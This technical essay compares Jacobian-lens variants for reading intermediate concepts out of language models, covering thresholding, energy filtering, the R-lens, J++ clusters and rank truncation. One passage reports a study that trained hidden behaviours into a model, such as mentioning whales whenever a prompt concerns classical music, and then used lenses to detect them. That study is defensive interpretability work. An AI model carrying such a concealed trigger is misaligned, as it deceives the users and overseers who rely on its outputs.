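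A lens that neither agrees with the output nor recovers known concepts can't be defended on the grounds that it reads intermediate steps. Nobody has shown that a Jacobian lens recovers such concepts on GPT-2. Testing this would need questions that a model of that size can answer in more than one step, and there may not be many.

### An apparent win from commas and spaces

The replication also set all but the largest 1% of the matrix's entries to zero, because the small entries might be mostly noise. The Jacobian lens then beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers.

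This happened because only nine different tokens ever ranked first in the readouts across all 60 prompts, and the top five contained only filler such as commas and spaces. The surviving weights belonged to two of the three coordinates in which GPT-2 is known to have extremely large values.

A matrix with weights in only two rows or two columns sends every activation to nearly the same plane. Normalization then fixes the length, so the result can vary only in its angle within that plane. If a single coordinate dominates, the readout has two possible forms, one for each sign. Such a lens can hardly respond to the text, but it can score well by ranking common tokens highly, because the next token is often common.

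GPT-2's final normalization makes this easier. It adds a learned offset, which gives each token a fixed score regardless of the input. Over a sample of 300,000 tokens, this score had a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. Removing the offset worsened the median rank at the first layer from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the Jacobian lens. A median rank of 40,992 is worse than random guessing, since GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. With the offset removed, the Jacobian lens still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers.

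Which entries a threshold keeps also depends on the choice of coordinates, as with an L1 penalty on a probe. An entry may be large only because of the scale of its coordinate. Anyone who tries a threshold should check how many different tokens rank first, and whether the score falls when they apply the lens to activations from unrelated text.

### Keeping the position pairs with the largest derivatives

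Yan and colleagues filtered the average instead of the finished matrix. For each pair of positions, from a source t to a target t′ at or after it, they measured the energy

E(t, t′) = ‖∂h′(t′)/∂h(t)‖²

where h is the activation at the source and h′ is the final state at the target. A small share of pairs held most of the energy. Some were pairs of a position with itself or a close neighbor. Others involved a few special positions that influenced many later ones or received influence from many earlier ones.

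They then averaged only the pairs with the most energy and tested the lenses on Qwen3-8B, using six sets of prompts like those of Gurnee and colleagues. One measure is the number of combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept is among the lens's top ten tokens. The other is the number of consecutive layers, ending at the last, at which the lens's top token is the true next token.

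| Position pairs in the average | Layers matching the next token | Concept count |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Top 50% by energy | 0.98 | 18.60 |
| Top 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Top 10% | 1.00 | 22.00 |
| Top 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| All except same position | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Keeping the top 20% raised the concept count by 18% overall. The count rose from 40.07 to 48.40 on multilingual prompts and from 14.40 to 19.03 on misspelled words, but fell from 16.58 to 16.35 on multi-step factual questions. The paper gives no error bars. It compares the filters on the same tasks it would use to choose one, so the best setting probably looks a little better than it is. The concept count also rises when a lens repeats a concept at many positions, including any where the model would not need it.

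The low-energy pairs, which Yan and colleagues describe as noise, have exact derivatives, so they aren't sampling noise in the sense used here. Their effect on the lens depends on whether their derivatives point the same way. If 20 of 100 pairs have derivatives of size 4 and the other 80 have derivatives of size 1, the large ones hold 80% of the energy, because energy is the square of size. But the lens averages the unsquared matrices, and 80 aligned derivatives of size 1 add up to as much as 20 aligned derivatives of size 4. If the 80 point in unrelated directions, their sum has a size of only about 9, and dropping them barely changes the lens.

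Selecting pairs by size therefore changes the estimand, and fitting on more text wouldn't make the filtered lens converge to J. The fall at 1% may be because too few pairs remain for a precise average, or because the remaining pairs come from unusual positions whose derivatives carry little information about concepts. All the lenses used the same 200 examples, so refitting the 1% lens on another 200 would help distinguish these explanations.

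Gurnee and colleagues, by contrast, considered dropping the prompts with the largest Jacobians. Size alone doesn't reveal whether a derivative is informative.

Adding λI to J increases the weight of the current position relative to later ones, because the residual stream's pass-through acts only within a position. Averaging only same-position pairs goes further in the same direction. It improved agreement with the next token but lowered the concept count, so a researcher who tuned λ to improve agreement might lose concepts without noticing.

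Yan and colleagues hoped that removing same-position pairs would leave a lens for concepts alone, but both measures fell. Ostrow and colleagues propose a filter to separate information by how fast it changes, not to improve the estimate of J. Their ω-lens multiplies the derivative at a lag of τ tokens by e^(−iωτ) before averaging, so ω = 0 gives the ordinary lens and larger values favor effects that alternate from token to token. In small transformers tracking hidden variables that cycled at known speeds, each variable's weight in the lens was greatest when ω matched its speed. They showed this for one training run, and suggest that the filter could isolate syntax in language models.

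### Changing the backward pass

The R-lens alters the derivatives themselves. Its developers suspected that errors build up as the backward pass goes through many layers, which would explain the incoherent tokens that Jacobian lenses often list for early layers. They borrowed rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method for dividing a network's output among its inputs.

The first rule treats ‖h‖ as a constant when differentiating a normalization layer that computes √d h/‖h‖. The layer's output does not depend on the length of h, so multiplying its true Jacobian by h gives zero, although the output is not zero. Multiplying the modified Jacobian by h gives the layer's actual output.

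The second rule applies to the SiLU activation function, z/(1 + e^(−z)), which many feed-forward blocks use. At z = 2 its output is 1.76 and its slope is 1.09, so slope times input is 2.18. The rule treats 1/(1 + e^(−z)) as a constant, which gives a slope of 0.88 and a product of 1.76, equal to the output. The third rule halves the derivative of a product of two terms that both depend on the activation, because slope times input would otherwise count the product twice.

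An ordinary derivative gives the effect of a small change in an activation, but a lens multiplies that derivative by the whole activation. The three rules make each component they modify consistent with this multiplication. The result estimates something closer to the activation's contribution to the final state than to the effect of a small change. The correction is incomplete because attention keeps its ordinary derivatives.

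The developers compared the R-lens with the Jacobian lens on five kinds of prompt, measuring how often the intermediate concept was among the top ten tokens, averaged over layers. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest ordinary model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. It did better on every other model they tested, with the largest advantage on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the Jacobian lens.

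Some of that advantage may come from lower noise. Removing steep terms from the derivatives should make them vary less between prompts, and a Jacobian lens needs the most prompts in early layers. Comparing both lenses at 1,000 prompts would show how much of the gap comes from the change of estimand.

The clear early readouts alone can't prove that early layers contain concepts the Jacobian lens misses, although the developers take them as proof. The lens could produce "Japan" by doing a lookup that the model performs later, as a tuned lens can. In an ablation on 30 multi-step questions, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate concept lowered accuracy more than removing the Jacobian or logit lens direction on nearly all models. This shows that the direction matters to the answer, but if "Japan" were not there yet, removing part of the representation of "sushi" would also hurt the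 answer.

Lenses for mixture-of-experts models have extra settings. According to the documentation of *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the released lens for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is the best-scoring version from a sweep. It multiplies the derivative by 4 where it passes through an expert shared by all tokens. The released lens for the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B doesn't use the mixture-of-experts rules. A lens chosen from a sweep by its score should be scored again on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

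### Averaging within clusters of activations

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, start from the observation that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average. Their J++ lens groups the activations at each layer into clusters and fits a separate Jacobian to each. With eight clusters, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs* describes the method, the lens is

J⁺⁺ = w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + w₈J₈

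where Jᵢ is the average Jacobian in cluster i. If each weight wᵢ equaled the cluster's share of the positions, this would be exactly the ordinary lens. Instead, the method fits the weights, which can be negative, so that the lens reads out known intermediate steps. One task asks how many chambers there are in the organ that pumps blood, and the lens should show "heart". Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that the weights mostly serve to discard clusters with poor readouts.

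Discarding a noisy cluster lowers an estimate's variance but adds bias. Suppose a direction's effect has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1 in a cluster containing 90% of positions, and a mean of 3 and a variance of 400 in the other 10%. The overall mean is 1.2. Dropping the small cluster gives an estimate centered on 1, with a squared bias of 0.04 but much lower variance.

| Independent positions | Mean squared error, all positions | Mean squared error, small cluster dropped |
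|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.413 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.040 |

Dropping the cluster improves the estimate of the overall average when there are fewer than about 1,000 independent positions, and worsens it when there are more. A researcher who would still drop the cluster with unlimited data must want a different average, perhaps one over positions where derivatives are informative about concepts. The weights in J++ are chosen by how well the lens reads concepts, so they aren't meant to minimize the error in J.

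The labeled tasks also make J++ partly supervised. It fits only eight numbers per layer to these tasks, so it has little room to memorize individual words, but the tasks resemble the tests researchers use to judge such lenses. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that J++ surfaces intermediate concepts more reliably than either the Jacobian lens or the R-lens, but they ask readers to treat their note like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting.

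*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs* provides an outside test on a different task. The researchers trained hidden behaviors into Qwen3.5-4B, such as mentioning whales whenever a prompt was about classical music. They then used three lenses to convert the main directions of weight change into ranked tokens. Across all layers, the highest-ranked whale token had a combined rank of 62 with the logit lens, 69 with the Jacobian lens and 4 with J++. J++ beat the logit lens in all 12 settings and the Jacobian lens in 11.

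The Jacobian lens improved the median rank over layers in 10 of the 12 settings but rarely improved the combined rank, because it placed the same unrelated tokens near the top at many layers. These tokens could come from sampling noise shared between layers or from the average itself. Fitting a second Jacobian lens on other passages would show which.

J++ did better with 64 prompts than the Jacobian lens did with 300, so sample size doesn't explain its advantage. But J++ also includes the R-lens rules, so the comparison can't show how much the clusters contribute. The researchers trained each hidden behavior only once and advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. When they decoded differences in activations instead of weights, J++ gave mixed results.

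A common set of tasks would make these variants easier to compare. A survey of lens variants, *the logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026), recommends WorkspaceBench, a benchmark built for lenses of this kind.

### Cutting the rank

Truncation keeps the k largest singular values of the matrix and sets the rest to zero. This saves computation, and it would reduce noise if the small singular values were mostly noise. On GPT-2 Medium, the engineer found that it took between 562 and 858 of the 1,024 dimensions, depending on the layer, to reach 90% of the sum of the squared singular values. The engineer concluded that the matrix is essentially full-rank and leaves little room for compression.

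That is a very flat spectrum. A square matrix of independent random numbers would need only about 520 dimensions. The residual stream is a likely reason, because it adds an identity matrix to J, and all the singular values of an identity matrix are equal.

Suppose a lens is exactly the identity plus an extra gain of 10 along 20 directions. It has 20 singular values of 11 and 1,004 of 1, whose squares add up to 3,424. Reaching 90% of that total takes 682 dimensions, well inside the engineer's range, even though the later layers add something along only 20. We therefore can't use the count for the whole matrix to judge whether the learned part is compressible. As with rank-limited tuned lenses, it makes sense to truncate the difference from the identity, J − I.

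The remaining tail may contain sampling noise, weak effects that are the same in every context, or strong effects that cancel between contexts. For noise to account for a tail with 10% of the squared total, the error in the fitted matrix would have to be about a third of the size of J, which is plausible for an early layer with few prompts but unlikely for a late layer with many. Ostrow and colleagues describe the case where strong effects cancel. A direction like this contributes little to the lens but may still be important to the model.

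A researcher can distinguish noise from consistent effects by fitting two lenses on separate prompts. The researcher takes a pair of singular directions from the first lens, u for the output and v for the input, and calculates u · (J₂ − I)v, where J₂ is the second lens. The result averages zero if the pair was only noise in the first lens, and is close to the effect's true size, however small, if the effect is consistent.

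Truncating directions with small singular values, when they carry signal rather than noise, harms some tokens far more than others. Ostrow and colleagues write a token's lens vector as a sum over singular directions, each weighted by its singular value and by how well its output direction aligns with the token's unembedding row. Suppose a token has an alignment of 0.02 with a direction whose singular value is 10, and nearly 1 with a direction whose singular value is 0.5. The two contributions are 0.2 and 0.5. Keeping only the first direction leaves about 14% of the squared length of the token's vector, and many other tokens share that direction.

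The directions that truncation keeps may also be unstable. Ostrow and colleagues point out that the leading directions of the average Jacobian stay close to those that contexts share only when the gaps between singular values are large compared with the context-specific remainder. When the spectrum is flat, the cutoff falls between nearly equal singular values, so a small change in the data can change which directions are kept.

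Truncation has worked better for images. *JLD* keeps 64 of 384 directions and weights them equally. Because it averages JᵀJ instead of J, a small eigenvalue means that direction has a small effect on nearly every image. The method measures distances between images and doesn't need a separate vector for each word.

### Relation maps and the low-rank inverse

Averaged Jacobians in language models are older than the Jacobian lens. Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, used one for each relation, such as the instrument that a musician plays. They approximated the model's computation by

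o ≈ βWs + b

where s is an intermediate activation for the subject, o is the final state that predicts the answer, W is the Jacobian averaged over a few examples of the relation, and b is an offset. They fitted the scale factor β because W alone understated how much the final state changes from one subject to another. A Jacobian lens has no offset, so normalization would cancel such a factor.

Averaging within one relation changes the estimand, as averaging within a cluster does, so the resulting map applies only to that relation. The examples share a template and a type of answer, so their Jacobians should vary less than those from general text, which may be why a few examples were enough.

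Hernandez and colleagues also inverted the map to edit the model's answer. To change it from o to o′, they shifted the subject's activation by W⁺(o′ − o), where W⁺ is an inverse built from only the largest singular values of W. Inverting a matrix divides by its singular values, so if these are 10 and 0.01, an error of 0.1 along each direction of the target becomes a shift of 0.01 along the first and 10 along the second. The directions in which W is least accurate would therefore dominate the full inverse, just as the directions in which activations barely vary dominate an unpenalized probe. A readout multiplies the second direction by 0.01 instead, so errors there do almost no harm. Researchers therefore have much more reason to truncate a Jacobian before inverting it than before using it as a readout.
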